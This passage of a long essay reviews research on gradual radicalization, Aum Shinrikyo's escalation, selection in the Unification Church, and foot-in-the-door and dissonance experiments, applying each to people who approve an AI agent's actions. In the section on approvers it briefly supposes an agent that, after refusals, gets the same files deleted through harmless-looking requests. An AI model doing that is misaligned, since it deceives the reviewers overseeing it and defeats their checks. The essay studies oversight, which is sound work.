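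McCauley and Moskalenko's 2026 restatement adds support from questionnaires. Studies using their Activism and Radicalism Intention Scales, which ask people what they would be willing to do for a cause, found that willingness to take legal action and willingness to take illegal or violent action are separate dimensions. The two should lie on one scale if protest were simply a milder form of terrorism. However, these questionnaires measure intentions, and few respondents will ever face the choice.

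Other researchers have come to similar views from practical work. *Beyond binary*, a study of closed records on people involved in terrorism, warns that any role recorded in a file may be temporary. People may move steadily towards violence, stay in non-violent roles, hold several roles at once, skip steps or go backwards. *Seeing through Troubled Water* (2025) argues that treating extremist beliefs and acts as one thing makes prevention less accurate, and recommends watching for behaviour that suggests a planned attack.

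McCauley and Moskalenko can hold that some people radicalize gradually and others suddenly because the slippery slope is only one of their twelve mechanisms. This also means that hardly any individual life could count against their theory, since a slow path can be attributed to the slippery slope and a fast one to grievance or despair. Finding out how common the slippery slope is requires counting cases.

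### Speed and order in the case files

The largest count for the United States is a dataset called Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS). Jensen and LaFree (2016), in *Empirical Assessment of Domestic Radicalization (EADR)*, report on 1,473 violent and non-violent extremists of all ideologies. For 597 of them the researchers could estimate how long radicalization took:

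| | Cases | One year or less | One to five years | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with an estimate | 597 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 39.7% |
| Islamist | 141 | 14.9% | 61.7% | 23.4% |
| Far right | 210 | 21.9% | 30.0% | 48.1% |

So about 82% took more than a year, but this is weaker evidence for a gradual path than it seems. The estimate is missing for three people in five. It also measures the time from the first sign of extremism, in word or deed, to when the person becomes publicly known as an extremist. A far-right activist who said the same things for eight years before a newspaper reported on them would count as having radicalized over eight years.

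Duration also doesn't measure the size of the steps. A man who holds extreme opinions for six years and then plants a bomb is in the slowest group, even though he went from opinion to violence in one large step. Someone who moves through a dozen small tasks in ten months is in the fastest. The 82% is therefore the share of slow cases, and the share that moved by small steps could be higher or lower.

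Jytte Klausen and her colleagues came closer to measuring steps. They searched court documents and news reports for dated signs of 24 kinds of behaviour, such as seeking out a new religious authority, cutting ties with society, or issuing threats. *Toward a Behavioral Model of Homegrown Radicalization Trajectories* (2016) presented the first 68 cases. *Dynamic, Graph-Based Risk Assessments for the Detection of Violent Extremist Radicalization Trajectories* (Jayasumana and Klausen, 2021) covered 299 American and British jihadists, each of whom took about ten hours to code.

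The median jihadist took 24 months to go from the first sign of radicalization to the final act. The mean was almost 34 months because a few people took a very long time. The standard deviation was 31 months, so the median is a poor predictor of how long any individual will take.

For comparison, Jayasumana and Klausen coded 21 violent "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. None of them is known to have met others in the movement offline, so they are the closest cases in these data to purely online radicalization. Their radicalization took 4.2 years on average, with a median of three, and two of the older killers took ten. This doesn't support the common fear that the internet turns people into killers within weeks, though 21 men are a very small sample. Over half of them had earlier links to other violent extremist movements, so it is also uncertain when their radicalization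 began.

Klausen's team also thinks that the order of events is partly predictable. *Radicalization Trajectories* (2020) started from the police department's four phases, tested them on dated biographies and identified sequences of behaviour that reliably came before terrorist crimes. *Terrorism as process narratives*, which examines what convicted terrorists read and watched before their arrest, also finds common sequences in cases that are otherwise unique. These results are evidence of some order, but part of that order is unavoidable. Klausen's list of behaviours includes both planning to travel abroad and travelling abroad, which people nearly always do in that order, as well as both steps towards violence and violence itself.

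Jensen and LaFree's team studied causes as well as timing. They wrote 56 life histories and analysed them with fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. A condition is necessary if it is present whenever the outcome is, and a combination is sufficient if the outcome follows whenever the combination is present. Two conditions appeared to be necessary for violence, as *Radicalization to Violence* (Jensen, Atwell Seate and James, 2018) also reports. They were a sense that one's community was a victim and a fundamental change in how the person saw the world. Together with psychological, emotional, material and group factors, these conditions formed eight sufficient pathways.

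Of the 35 violent cases in the analysis, 15 (43%) fitted none of the eight pathways. The results also raise some doubt about Moghaddam's ground floor, though they do not refute it. A feeling that one's group is a victim is close to what he had in mind. But Jensen and LaFree found that economic deprivation and poor education were no more common among extremists than in the general population, so the feeling seems to have little to do with the person's own circumstances.

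### Aum Shinrikyo, 1984 to 1995

Individual biographies don't show how a whole organization can escalate. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, went from teaching yoga to using nerve gas in eleven years, and its members' trials revealed who had known what.

| Date | Step | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Shoko Asahara opens a small yoga school in Tokyo | All his students |
| 1986 | The first followers give up jobs, families and property to live as renunciates | All members |
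| September 1988 | A follower, Terayuki Majima, dies after senior members plunge him into cold water during ascetic training; they burn the body in secret | Asahara and those involved |
| February 1989 | Senior members kill Shuji Taguchi, who knew of Majima's death and wanted to leave | Asahara and a handful of others |
| November 1989 | Senior members murder Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, with his wife and baby son | The same small circle; the group publicly denies it |
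| February 1990 | Asahara and 24 followers stand for parliament, and all lose | Everyone; members campaign in the streets |
| April 1990 | A team sprays what it believes to be botulinum toxin around Tokyo, without effect | Leaders and the team |
| June 1994 | A team releases the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people within days | Leaders and the team |
| March 1995 | Five members release sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands | Leaders and those involved |

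By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, including more than a thousand renunciates. Nearly all members had endorsed the yoga, and the renunciates had also endorsed giving up their old lives and accepted harsh physical training as a way to purify themselves. Asahara preached that a spiritual master could do someone a kindness by killing them to send them to a better rebirth, so members could know of a doctrine that excused killing. But they did not know that anyone had acted on it, and many believed the denials. Prosecutors eventually charged about 190 people, roughly 2% of the membership, many with lesser offences.

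The group as a whole therefore escalated step by step, but very few of its members did. Tomomitsu Niimi was one of them. He took part in the murders of Taguchi and the Sakamoto family and in both sarin attacks. Others joined the killing at a late stage. Kenichi Hirose and Toru Toyoda, two of the men who released the gas on the subway, had trained as physicists and worked on the group's weapons, but had not killed anyone before.

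The steps were not of equal size either. Majima's death looks like a true slippery slope, since the treatment that killed him was an extreme form of the training that everyone present already accepted. Taguchi died next for a different reason: he could have exposed the cover-up when Aum was about to apply for legal recognition as a religion. Hiding one crime gave the leaders a reason to commit a worse one, whether or not their standards had changed. Aum tried to poison a city only five months after it murdered a family, with a humiliating election defeat in between.

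Someone overseeing an AI agent can learn as much from the ordinary members as from Niimi. These members sincerely approved every step they saw, and those steps stayed fairly mild. Their approval gave the leaders money, buildings and trained scientists, which the leaders used for purposes they did not mention. An approver who sees only some of an agent's actions could be in the same position, even with steady standards and a clear conscience.

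### The problem of tracing paths backwards

Most people with radical opinions never commit violence. The polls cited earlier suggest this, and both *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum* and Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence?* point it out. Yet researchers who trace paths to violence mostly start with people who committed it. The New York police built their four stages from five prominent terrorist cases, then applied them to three more American cases and two groups of extremists in New York, and reported a consistent trajectory in all of them. Klausen's team included only people who had a terrorism conviction, had died committing a terrorist act or had identified themselves as foreign fighters.

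When we look back at the paths of people who became violent, we can see a step-by-step escalation even if nothing was pushing them toward violence. Suppose that involvement in a movement has levels from 0 (out) to 5 (violence), and that everyone starts at level 1. Each month, a fair coin decides whether a person goes up or down one level. Anyone who reaches 0 leaves for good. In this random walk, one person in five eventually reaches level 5, and the other four drop out.

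A researcher who interviewed only the violent fifth would hear a remarkably consistent story. Every one of them reached level 2 first, then 3, then 4, and then violence. It would be natural to conclude that each level prepares people for the next. But at every level the chance of going down was exactly as high as the chance of going up. The researcher would have missed this by never meeting the four who left. (How far dropout can explain the growing extremism of real groups is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

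The example assumes that people move one level at a time, so it gives no reason to doubt that real steps are small. But it undermines the idea that an orderly climb is evidence of a force driving it. It also shows why asking more terrorists about their past would not help, however honest and detailed their answers were.

Comparing violent extremists with non-violent ones is better, and PIRUS contains both. Holding other factors constant, Jensen and LaFree found that violence was strongly correlated with having a criminal record from before radicalization and with belonging to a clique, a small and close-knit set of fellow extremists. Neither is a floor on Moghaddam's staircase, because the criminal record predates radicalization and clique membership concerns a person's associates more than their beliefs. This comparison is also limited, because the non-violent people in PIRUS had all become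 extreme enough for someone to notice.

The evidence that radicalization follows a fixed sequence is weak. Lygre found no evidence for the transitions between stages, and rival models put different stages in different orders. There is much better evidence that radicalization is usually slow. In both PIRUS and Klausen's data, most people who became known as extremists, or committed terrorist crimes, had shown signs of extremism for a year or more. These data are biased towards people who completed the process, but the claim is only about them. Former members of several armed groups also agree that lethal tasks came after lesser ones. It is hard to see why they would all invent this, though the groups' fear of informers may explain much of the pattern.

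These data can't establish whether taking one step makes a person more likely to take the next. The early steps may have changed Michailov, or he may already have been willing to drive that carriage. Only an experiment that randomly assigned who took the early steps could distinguish these explanations, and no one can run that experiment on terrorism.

People who approve AI actions are easier to study than people drawn into extremism, because a software company can keep a record of every session, including the thousands in which a series of small approvals did no harm. It can follow each session from the first approval and count how many led to harm.

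## Whether members change or the doubters leave

Members of a demanding group often say they endorsed every stage of their involvement, partly because most people who balked at a stage have left. Like the dropouts in the random walk, those people are missing when a researcher questions the members.

Selection is a change in a group's average attitude caused by people who disagree leaving, not by anyone changing their mind. It can make a group seem to have radicalized its members when it has only lost the moderate ones.

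### How an average moves when nobody changes

Ten people come to a group's first meeting. Their support for its cause runs from 1 to 10, with one person at each score, so the average is 5.5. The group asks everyone to give up their weekends, and those who score below 5 leave. The average is now 7.5. Then the group asks the rest to give up their jobs, and those below 8 leave. The average of the remaining three is 9. They sincerely endorsed both demands, but their opinions are the same as when they arrived.

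In a real group, some people probably change as well. If those last three had also grown keener and now averaged 11, on a scale with no upper limit, the rise from 5.5 to 11 would have two parts:

- Selection: the stayers' average at the start minus everyone's average at the start, or 9 − 5.5 = 3.5.
- Change: the stayers' average now minus their own average at the start, or 11 − 9 = 2.

This calculation needs a starting score for everyone, including those who left, which interviews with members years later can't supply. The 2 also doesn't measure how much the group would change an average person, since the three who stayed may have been unusually receptive.

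Selection alone cannot raise the average in this example above 10, because no one arrived with a higher score. If all the members of a group hold a belief that none of them held on arrival, people must have changed. Selection can therefore explain growing zeal more easily than it can explain a new doctrine.

### Two counts from the Unification Church

The Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954, became notorious in the West in the 1970s. Its young converts left promising careers to sell flowers in the street and married partners Moon picked for them. Two researchers counted the people the church failed to recruit as well as those who joined.

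In 1980 the American psychiatrist Marc Galanter published a study of 104 people who began a 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days 71% left, and 9% eventually joined. Barker's London study followed more than a thousand people who attended a residential workshop in 1979. Barker reports that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left voluntarily within two years. A 1984 review of Barker's book in The Spectator gives the figures as 10% who joined for more than a week and 4% who were full-time members two years later.

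These percentages all refer to the people who started. Dividing each by the one before gives the share who stayed at each stage:

| Study | Stage | Share of those at this stage who went on |
|---|---|---|
| Galanter | From the first two days to further workshops | 29% |
| Galanter | From further workshops to joining | 31% |
| Barker | From the workshop to joining for more than a week | 10% |
| Barker | From joining to full-time membership two years later | 40% |

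The last figure is approximate. Some accounts of the London cohort say that 8% joined and fewer than 4% remained, which would make the figure a little under half. Some also say that 90% had "no further involvement", but Barker says only that they did not join, and Galanter's figures show that people can go on to further workshops without joining.

In London, then, people who had joined were about four times as likely to stay for two years as guests were to join at all. Selection alone would produce this pattern, without the church gaining more influence over people the longer they stayed. Once the least interested people have gone, those who remain are less likely to leave, even if nobody's attitude has changed since the first evening.

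The counts also start only after people had agreed to attend a workshop, so everyone in them had already accepted at least one invitation that others turned down.

High turnover helps explain why the public thought the Unification Church was much bigger than it was. Barker once said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain. Indignant listeners called in, including the chair of a group that campaigned against the church, who knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Both could have been right, since hundreds may have joined and then left. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, notes that people were more likely to count converts than defectors, because the movement wanted to look successful and its opponents wanted it to look impossible to escape.

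The people who joined also differed from those who did not. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) reports two of Galanter's comparisons. Joiners had a stronger need to belong than guests who did not join, and people who considered joining but dropped out had more ties outside the church. Barker found differences in thinking and emotion between converts and other workshop guests. Her survey covered 224 British members and 217 people who attended workshops, according to the data catalogue BRIN. But the members answered after they had joined, so membership may have caused some of the differences.

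### Friends inside and outside the group

The best-known theory of how people join such groups came from an earlier study of the same church. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) observed its first American followers from early 1962 to mid-1963, when it had only 21 converts in the United States. They proposed seven conditions for conversion, each necessary and together sufficient, and compared them to a funnel because each condition leaves fewer candidates. The first six were enough for someone to profess the belief sincerely. The seventh turned a believer into a "total convert", who put their life at the group's disposal.

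Lofland and Stark's model fitted all their data, but they had full information on only 15 converts and had built the model from those same people. Later researchers tried it on other groups. Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies, including the original one. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) tested the model on American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose members chant and recruit but keep their homes and jobs.

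| Condition | Case studies that fit, out of ten (Greil and Rudy) | Nichiren Shoshu converts (Snow and Phillips) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting, acute tension | 7, and 1 in part | 69% recalled spiritual problems, but some converts noticed their problems only after joining |
| A religious approach to problems | 6, and 2 in part | 22% |
| Seeing oneself as a religious seeker | 6 | 22% |
| A turning point in life | 5, and 2 in part | 72% mentioned an event that might count |
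| An emotional bond with a member | 8 | Friends or relatives recruited 82% |
| Weak or absent ties outside | 6 | Unnecessary; some outside ties grew stronger |
| Intensive contact with members | 9 | Essential |

Personal bonds and intensive contact are the best-supported factors. Greil and Rudy credit all ten groups with intensive contact, but their own table records no evidence for the Mormons. They also count a UFO group because it demanded total commitment, even though it discouraged contact between members. Weak outside ties mattered mainly in groups that the public looked down on and that required a complete break with ordinary life. This makes sense because a convert's parents have less reason to object to evening chanting than to a marriage arranged by Moon.

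The evidence for the other conditions is weaker because it depends on what converts remember. One Nichiren Shoshu member had thought himself "pretty cool" before he joined and decided afterwards that he had been a total loser. Snow and Phillips argue that the remembered misery can be a result of conversion instead of its cause. McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, asks how far sociologists have mistaken the parts any good story needs, such as trouble and a turning point, for stages of conversion.

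Even the 82% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from testimonies in the movement's own newspaper by recruits who had stayed, with an average membership of 20 months. Members may have invited many other friends who said no, and without a count of them the figure cannot show that having a friend in the group makes a person more likely to join. Galanter's comparison is better on this point because it includes people who went home without joining.

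Lofland and Stark's cases suggest how personal bonds affect belief and membership. A newly married student began to accept the doctrine as he grew close to two of the members, but his wife could not accept it. One night, before a prayer meeting, he announced in tears that he was finished with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and it took him months to stop believing it. By contrast, another convert, Lester, admitted weeks after turning his life over to the group's American leader that he had not entirely reconciled its teaching with his intellect.

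So the people who leave are not always the doubters. The student still believed when leaving, while Lester stayed despite having doubts. Greil and Rudy also cite research by Robert Balch, who found that active participants in the UFO group persistently doubted its leaders' worldview. If friendship decides who stays, a group can keep people who do not endorse what it asks of them. This is why the claim that members endorsed every stage is only partly true by construction.

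Lofland and Stark also have some of the better evidence that people changed. Most of the converts they studied had previously believed in a vague "New Age" that would arrive gradually, and came to expect that God would restore the whole world by 1967 only when they converted. Selection could explain a shared taste for the supernatural, but not a belief they acquired on conversion. Members also spent 11 months persuading a lukewarm German woman to give up her apartment and live with them. Within two months of moving in she was totally dedicated, and she later went back to Germany as a missionary. Selection can't explain that change, though she may have agreed to move because she was already becoming keener.

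### The dispute over brainwashing

In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. Many people could explain it only as mind control. Parents were already paying "deprogrammers" to abduct their adult children from religious groups and hold them until they renounced their faith. The practice won more public sympathy after Jonestown. Barker (1986) found in *Religious Movements* that psychologists and psychiatrists tended to support the brainwashing explanation, while most sociologists rejected it.

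Its supporters drew on the psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who had studied "thought reform" in Communist China. Lifton listed eight features of an environment meant to control people completely, including control of communication, constant confession, and a jargon that discourages questions. Some of the people he studied had been prisoners who could not drop out, so the departure of doubters cannot explain any changes in them. But their situation was very different from that of a guest who could go home on Sunday night.

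Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist, applied similar ideas to the new religions. By 1979 she had interviewed nearly 300 current and former members and was struck by how alike their accounts of recruitment were. She argued that the groups kept members through social and psychological pressures that narrowed their attention, limited their relationships and devalued reasoning.

Barker replied with her count. If nine guests in ten refused to join and most of the others soon left, people could resist the church's techniques, and the effects could be reversed. This mattered because some anti-cult groups were telling parents that they would never see their children again without drastic measures.

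Defenders of the brainwashing explanation answered that no serious advocate had claimed it worked on everyone. They also thought it remarkable that a short workshop could turn even 4% of its guests into full-time missionaries. They were right that a low rate of joining is compatible with a strong influence on a few people, but it is equally compatible with no special influence, if a few of the guests were already looking for a group like this one. To tell these two explanations apart, someone would have to invite people at random and compare them with similar people who were not invited, which neither Galanter nor Barker did.

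Singer's interviews had the same weakness as the submissions to the Victorian inquiry. Former members can describe what recruiters did and how it felt, which a headcount leaves out, but they can't show how often the methods work.

Survey results also depend on which former members are included. Barker's review found that deprogrammed members condemned their old groups much more than those who left on their own. Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and a colleague surveyed 426 former members, 70% of whom had been deprogrammed. Michael Langone later surveyed 301, of whom 13% had been deprogrammed. The two samples could give very different pictures of the same group. Deprogrammed members may have been more critical because deprogrammers taught them to see themselves as victims, or because parents hired deprogrammers mainly in the worst cases.

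An outsider who attends a workshop can report on the pressure without having joined or escaped the group. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes three days she spent under an assumed identity at a Unification camp in California. She did not find the brainwashing techniques she expected, but the members' subtle methods of socialization influenced her. According to the Spectator's review, members never left a guest alone, and one in Liverpool flattered Barker by telling her that she had a beautiful nose. Galanti's account shows that a workshop can affect even someone who came to study it, though one visitor's experience is not enough to establish how large or lasting the effect usually is.

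The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki later moved the argument from why people join charismatic groups to what happens to them afterwards. His theory, reprinted with a long defence in Zablocki (2005), assumes that these groups are easy and attractive to enter. It tries to explain how a group turns a minority of its members into "deployable agents", people who will obey even when nobody is watching. In his account, the group strips away their old identity and gives them a new one that depends on belonging.

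In this theory, the result is higher "exit costs", meaning what a member expects to lose by leaving. Zablocki suggests thinking of them as the bribe it would take to get the member to leave. Someone who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would leave only for $1 million or more.

Barker's 90% is not evidence against this version, because those guests never became members. Her finding that most joiners left within two years is more relevant, since it shows that exit costs were not high enough to keep most of them in. But the theory is about the few who stayed, and we learn little from it about them. Their loyalty doesn't confirm the theory either. Zablocki infers high exit costs from members' panic at the thought of losing the group, but people can also panic at the thought of losing something they freely love. He claimed only to offer a testable theory, and presented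 the evidence separately.

How hard it is to leave a group also affects how to interpret a member's agreement. When leaving is easy, most of those who stay probably do endorse the group, but much of the agreement among them may exist because doubters left. Staying is weaker evidence of endorsement when leaving is hard, since fewer doubters can go. Barker's London figures are more consistent with leaving being easy, at least for the church as a whole.

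### Selection among approvers and requests

The studies of recruits did not examine software approvals, so applying them to AI oversight is an inference. One developer answered all twelve requests in the branch cleanup, so dropout cannot explain any slip in that person's standards between the first request and the last. Over months and across many approvers, however, selection could change who is still approving and what they have to approve.

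In a hypothetical company, ten reviewers receive equal numbers of an agent's requests. Seven approve 95% of them and three stricter ones approve 70%, so the overall rate is 87.5%. The strict reviewers slow everyone down, and within a year they have all moved to other work. If the company doesn't replace them, the approval rate rises to 95% even though no reviewer has become more lenient. A manager who saw only the rate might order refresher training for the seven who remain, but that would not bring back the objections of the three who left.

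Selection could also work in the opposite direction. Users who switch off permission prompts drop out of the statistics on prompts, and they may be the most trusting users. Those who keep the prompts on would then look more careful than users in general. A high approval rate among those who kept the prompts on would not show how those who switched them off would have answered.

The mix of requests can also change. A reviewer might approve 95% of requests to read files and 40% of requests to delete them. If the agent makes equal numbers of each, the overall approval rate is 67.5%. If the agent learns from refusals and requests fewer deletions, so that 90% of its requests are to read files, the rate rises to 89.5% with the reviewer's standards unchanged. The agent could have stopped attempting deletions it shouldn't make, which would be good, or it could have found a way to get the same files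 deleted through requests that look harmless.

A company could separate these effects from a real change in standards by giving the same reviewers a fixed set of requests at the start and again later. It would also need to keep the early decisions of reviewers who have since left, and the requests they refused.

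## Whether agreeing once makes people agree again

If reviewers judged the same requests in January and December and approved more of them the second time, their employer would know that their standards had slipped but not why. One possible cause is a commitment effect, in which agreeing to one request makes someone more likely to agree to a later one.

Repeated approval can have causes other than commitment. By step 12 of the branch cleanup, the developer may be pressing "yes" out of habit, trusting the agent because eleven commands caused no trouble, or comparing the deletion only with step 11. A developer who took over at step 12 and read a colleague's log could develop the same trust and make the same comparison, so neither depends on having given the earlier approvals oneself. Habit does depend on the person's own answers, but it takes repetition and would form just as well on trivial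 prompts. The cleanest evidence for a commitment effect therefore comes from experiments with a single earlier request. Who receives that request must be assigned at random, because people who agree once may already be more inclined to agree.

### Freedman and Fraser's two experiments

The best-known version of the effect is the foot-in-the-door technique, which means making a small request first to improve the odds that a person will agree to a large one. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, tested it on residents of Palo Alto, California. In the first experiment, a man from an invented consumers' group telephoned housewives picked at random from the directory. Three days later he called again and asked to send five or six men to the woman's home for two hours to count and classify her household products.

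| Group | First call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Asked her to answer a few questions about household soaps, and put them to her if she agreed | 52.8% |
| Agreement only | Asked the same, but then said he was only lining up respondents | 33.3% |
| Familiarization | Described the group and its survey, and asked for nothing | 27.8% |
| Control | No first call | 22.2% |

These percentages fit groups of 36 women, so the famous difference is between 19 women in one group and 8 in the other. With groups that small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 9 to 52 percentage points.

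The agreement-only group, which is not the one textbooks quote, is most like someone who approves an AI agent's commands, because an approver agrees to a command and the agent then does the work. In that group, 12 women accepted the visit, compared with 10 in the group that had only heard about the survey and 8 in the group that had heard nothing. Differences of two and four women could easily be due to chance. Most of the increase appeared only when the women had answered the survey questions.

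About a third of the women refused even the soap survey, and none of them later accepted the visit. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the paper for psychology teachers, notes that the published figures include these refusals and so understate how often women who agreed to the survey also agreed to the visit. That rate would be about 79%, but it isn't comparable with the control group's 22.2%, because the control group includes women who would have refused the survey if asked. Leaving the refusers out of only one group would bring back the selection problem that random assignment was meant to solve. If a third of the control group would also have refused both requests, the fair comparison is 79% with about 33%.

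The second experiment is more famous and harder to interpret. Researchers visited homes and asked residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know what anyone had been asked, requested permission to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. Of the people first asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed, compared with 47% of those who had received one of the other three requests and under 20% of those who had not been visited before.

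A moved reference point does not easily explain the 47%, because signing a petition about litter does not make a billboard about driving look like a small next step. Something about the person or their view of such requests seems to have changed. However, as Macmillan Learning points out, the results count everyone who received a first request, whether or not they agreed, and the paper never reports how many did. The experiment therefore shows an effect of being asked, but not how much of that effect came from agreeing. It also involved only 112 people, and the researchers assigned whole blocks to each condition. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than 112 independent answers would be.

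### The average effect, and when it reverses

Later experiments found a much smaller effect on average. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found a correlation of 0.17, even under the best conditions. This is equivalent to 58.5% of people agreeing after a small first request and 41.5% agreeing without one, when about half agree overall. The correlation in the 1966 household experiment was about 0.32, nearly twice as large.

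The technique worked only when the topic was prosocial, meaning that agreeing helped other people or a good cause. A reward for the first request affected the result, but the time between the two requests did not.

The same meta-analysis covered the opposite technique, door-in-the-face, which begins with a request so large that people refuse it and then retreats to a smaller one. Its effect was about as big, at 0.15, but only if the second request followed quickly. This complicates any simple story in which each yes makes the next more likely and each no makes it less so. An agent that asks to delete every old branch on the server, gets a refusal, and immediately asks to delete only 34 might do better than one that asked for the 34 straight away. (The technique also needs a prosocial topic, so it may have little force with software commands.)

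The original household study is hard to repeat exactly. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski published a direct replication in 2020, using data from Poland in 2003 and Ukraine in 2013. Macmillan Learning doubts that anyone today would let five or six strange men into her home on the strength of a phone call. If nearly every woman refuses out of fear for her safety, a small first request can do little to increase agreement, and a failed replication would be stronger evidence of changed attitudes to strangers than of anything about commitment. Different results in California and Ukraine therefore need not mean that the original result was a fluke.

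*Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001) is more useful for judging software because its setting was a website, with no person present to please or disappoint. The researchers invited 1,008 people from email lists to visit a humanitarian organization's site. Some pages asked for a donation directly, while others first asked the visitor to sign a petition. Signing first increased compliance with the donation request. But the cause was charitable, which is the condition that the 1984 meta-analysis identified and that a request to run a script lacks.

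Burger (1999) argues in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* that the results vary this much because a first request sets off several psychological processes at once, of which he identifies six. People may draw conclusions about themselves from having agreed, want to be consistent, or feel committed to what they have begun. They may look to what others do, or explain the request or their own answer in ways that make the next request more or less welcome. They may also show reactance, which is resistance to a threat to one's freedom to choose. The technique works when the processes that favour agreement dominate, but it can fail or backfire if reactance dominates or people learn that hardly anyone else agrees.

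Burger's account fits the mixed record, but like McCauley and Moskalenko's twelve mechanisms, it can explain almost any result afterwards, because some of its six processes make people more likely to agree again and others make them less likely. It is more useful as a list of things to check beforehand. Reactance is worth checking for in approvers, since a developer interrupted by the same agent for the twelfth time in ten minutes may be annoyed enough to refuse or to switch the prompts off.

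### Self-perception and cognitive dissonance

In both classic explanations, acts shape attitudes, but by different routes. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people often work out what they think by looking at what they do, as an observer would. Suppose a woman with no firm views on road safety puts a small sign about it in her window, without being paid or forced to. When a second visitor arrives with a new request, she looks back at what she did and infers that she must care about the subject, or that she is the sort of person who supports good causes. She then answers as such a person would, having felt no conflict at any point.

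Cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger set out in 1957, concerns the discomfort people feel when two things they believe conflict. A man who thinks of himself as honest, for example, feels uncomfortable after telling a lie. He can't take back the lie, but he can reduce the discomfort by deciding that what he said was more or less true, telling himself that the lie was trivial, or blaming his unease on something else. If someone had forced him to lie, or had paid him well for it, he would already have an explanation and less need to change his mind. McCauley and Moskalenko's self-justifying recruits follow this second route.

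For the branch cleanup, the theories make different predictions. Self-perception could begin at step 1, since listing branches conflicts with nothing and might still lead the developer to think "I'm someone who lets this agent get on with it". Dissonance needs a step that the developer had doubts about, such as deleting the two unmerged branches at step 5. (Self-perception also serves as a loose analogy for how training on approved actions may change a model, a subject for a later section.)

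*To comply or not comply* tested self-perception in a telephone experiment that included people who refused. Callers asked 30 people to answer eight questions, which almost everyone agrees to do, and 32 others to answer fifty, which almost everyone refuses. A different organization then asked both groups to answer thirty questions. If people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, those who had just refused should conclude that they are not the type to help with surveys. As predicted, people agreed more often after the small request, and less often after the large one, than people who had received no first call. In the door-in-the-face technique, refusing a large request makes people more likely to accept a smaller one. That did not happen here, perhaps because the second request came from a different organization and so was not a concession.

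The broader evidence supports the theory less well. If the theory is right, people should learn more about themselves from agreeing to something laborious than from agreeing to something easy, so a more demanding first request should produce a bigger effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found no such relationship and judged the theory seriously flawed. The role of rewards does fit the theory, since payment gives people another reason for having said yes, but it fits dissonance theory equally well.

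### The 39-laboratory test of dissonance

Dissonance researchers have relied heavily on induced compliance, in which participants write an essay arguing for something they oppose. The experimenter tells some of them that they are free to decline and gives others little choice. If dissonance drives attitude change, the people who chose freely should move further towards the position they argued for, because they cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

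A team led by David Vaidis ran the largest test of this prediction, based on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper that had ten people in each group. Researchers in 39 laboratories recruited 4,898 participants and included 3,822 in the main analysis. The study was a registered report, meaning that experts approved the design and analysis before anyone collected data. *When Replication Fails* (2024), by Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues including Vaidis, summarizes the result and responds to critics. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the free-choice and low-choice groups, but both groups disliked the position they had argued for less than people who had written an essay on a neutral subject did.

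The critics' main objection is that the low-choice group may have felt free enough to experience dissonance, in which case both groups changed for the same reason. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones noticed that members of the low-choice group rated their freedom at about the midpoint of the scale. The objection is serious, and it is plausible because modern consent forms stress that participation is voluntary. Sleegers and colleagues reply that nine earlier studies reported even more perceived choice in their low-choice groups and still presented their results as support for the theory. They also note that researchers have never agreed whether choice works in an all-or-nothing way or by degrees.

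In another commentary, Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. Dissonance theory predicts this, but the finding is only a correlation. People with strong opinions may both resist changing them and resent having to argue against them, which would produce the same pattern without any dissonance. Among people who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer changed less, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

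Other objections seem weaker. The study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and participants might have blamed their discomfort on masks or illness instead of the essay. But this should have prevented attitude change in both essay groups, and attitudes changed in both. Critics also suggested that a short filler task before the essay had weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answer that, if so, dissonance would hardly ever occur in everyday life, because people are nearly always in the middle of something.

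The older studies are less reassuring than their number suggests. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 experiments using the essay procedure. Excluding their own, the median number of people per condition was 13.5, and none had registered its plan in advance. A comparison of two groups needs 86 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. With 14 in each, the chance is about 20%. Since the literature is full of successes from groups that small, many failures probably went unpublished, unless the real effect is far larger than usual.

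The essay writers' attitudes still changed in the replication, so it doesn't show that actions have no effect on attitudes. The change may have come from dissonance that the low-choice group also felt. Thinking up arguments for a position may also make it more persuasive. Most permission prompts require no arguments, so if this second explanation is right, an approver who presses "yes" would change their attitude less than one who has to type a justification.

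### "When Prophecy Fails"

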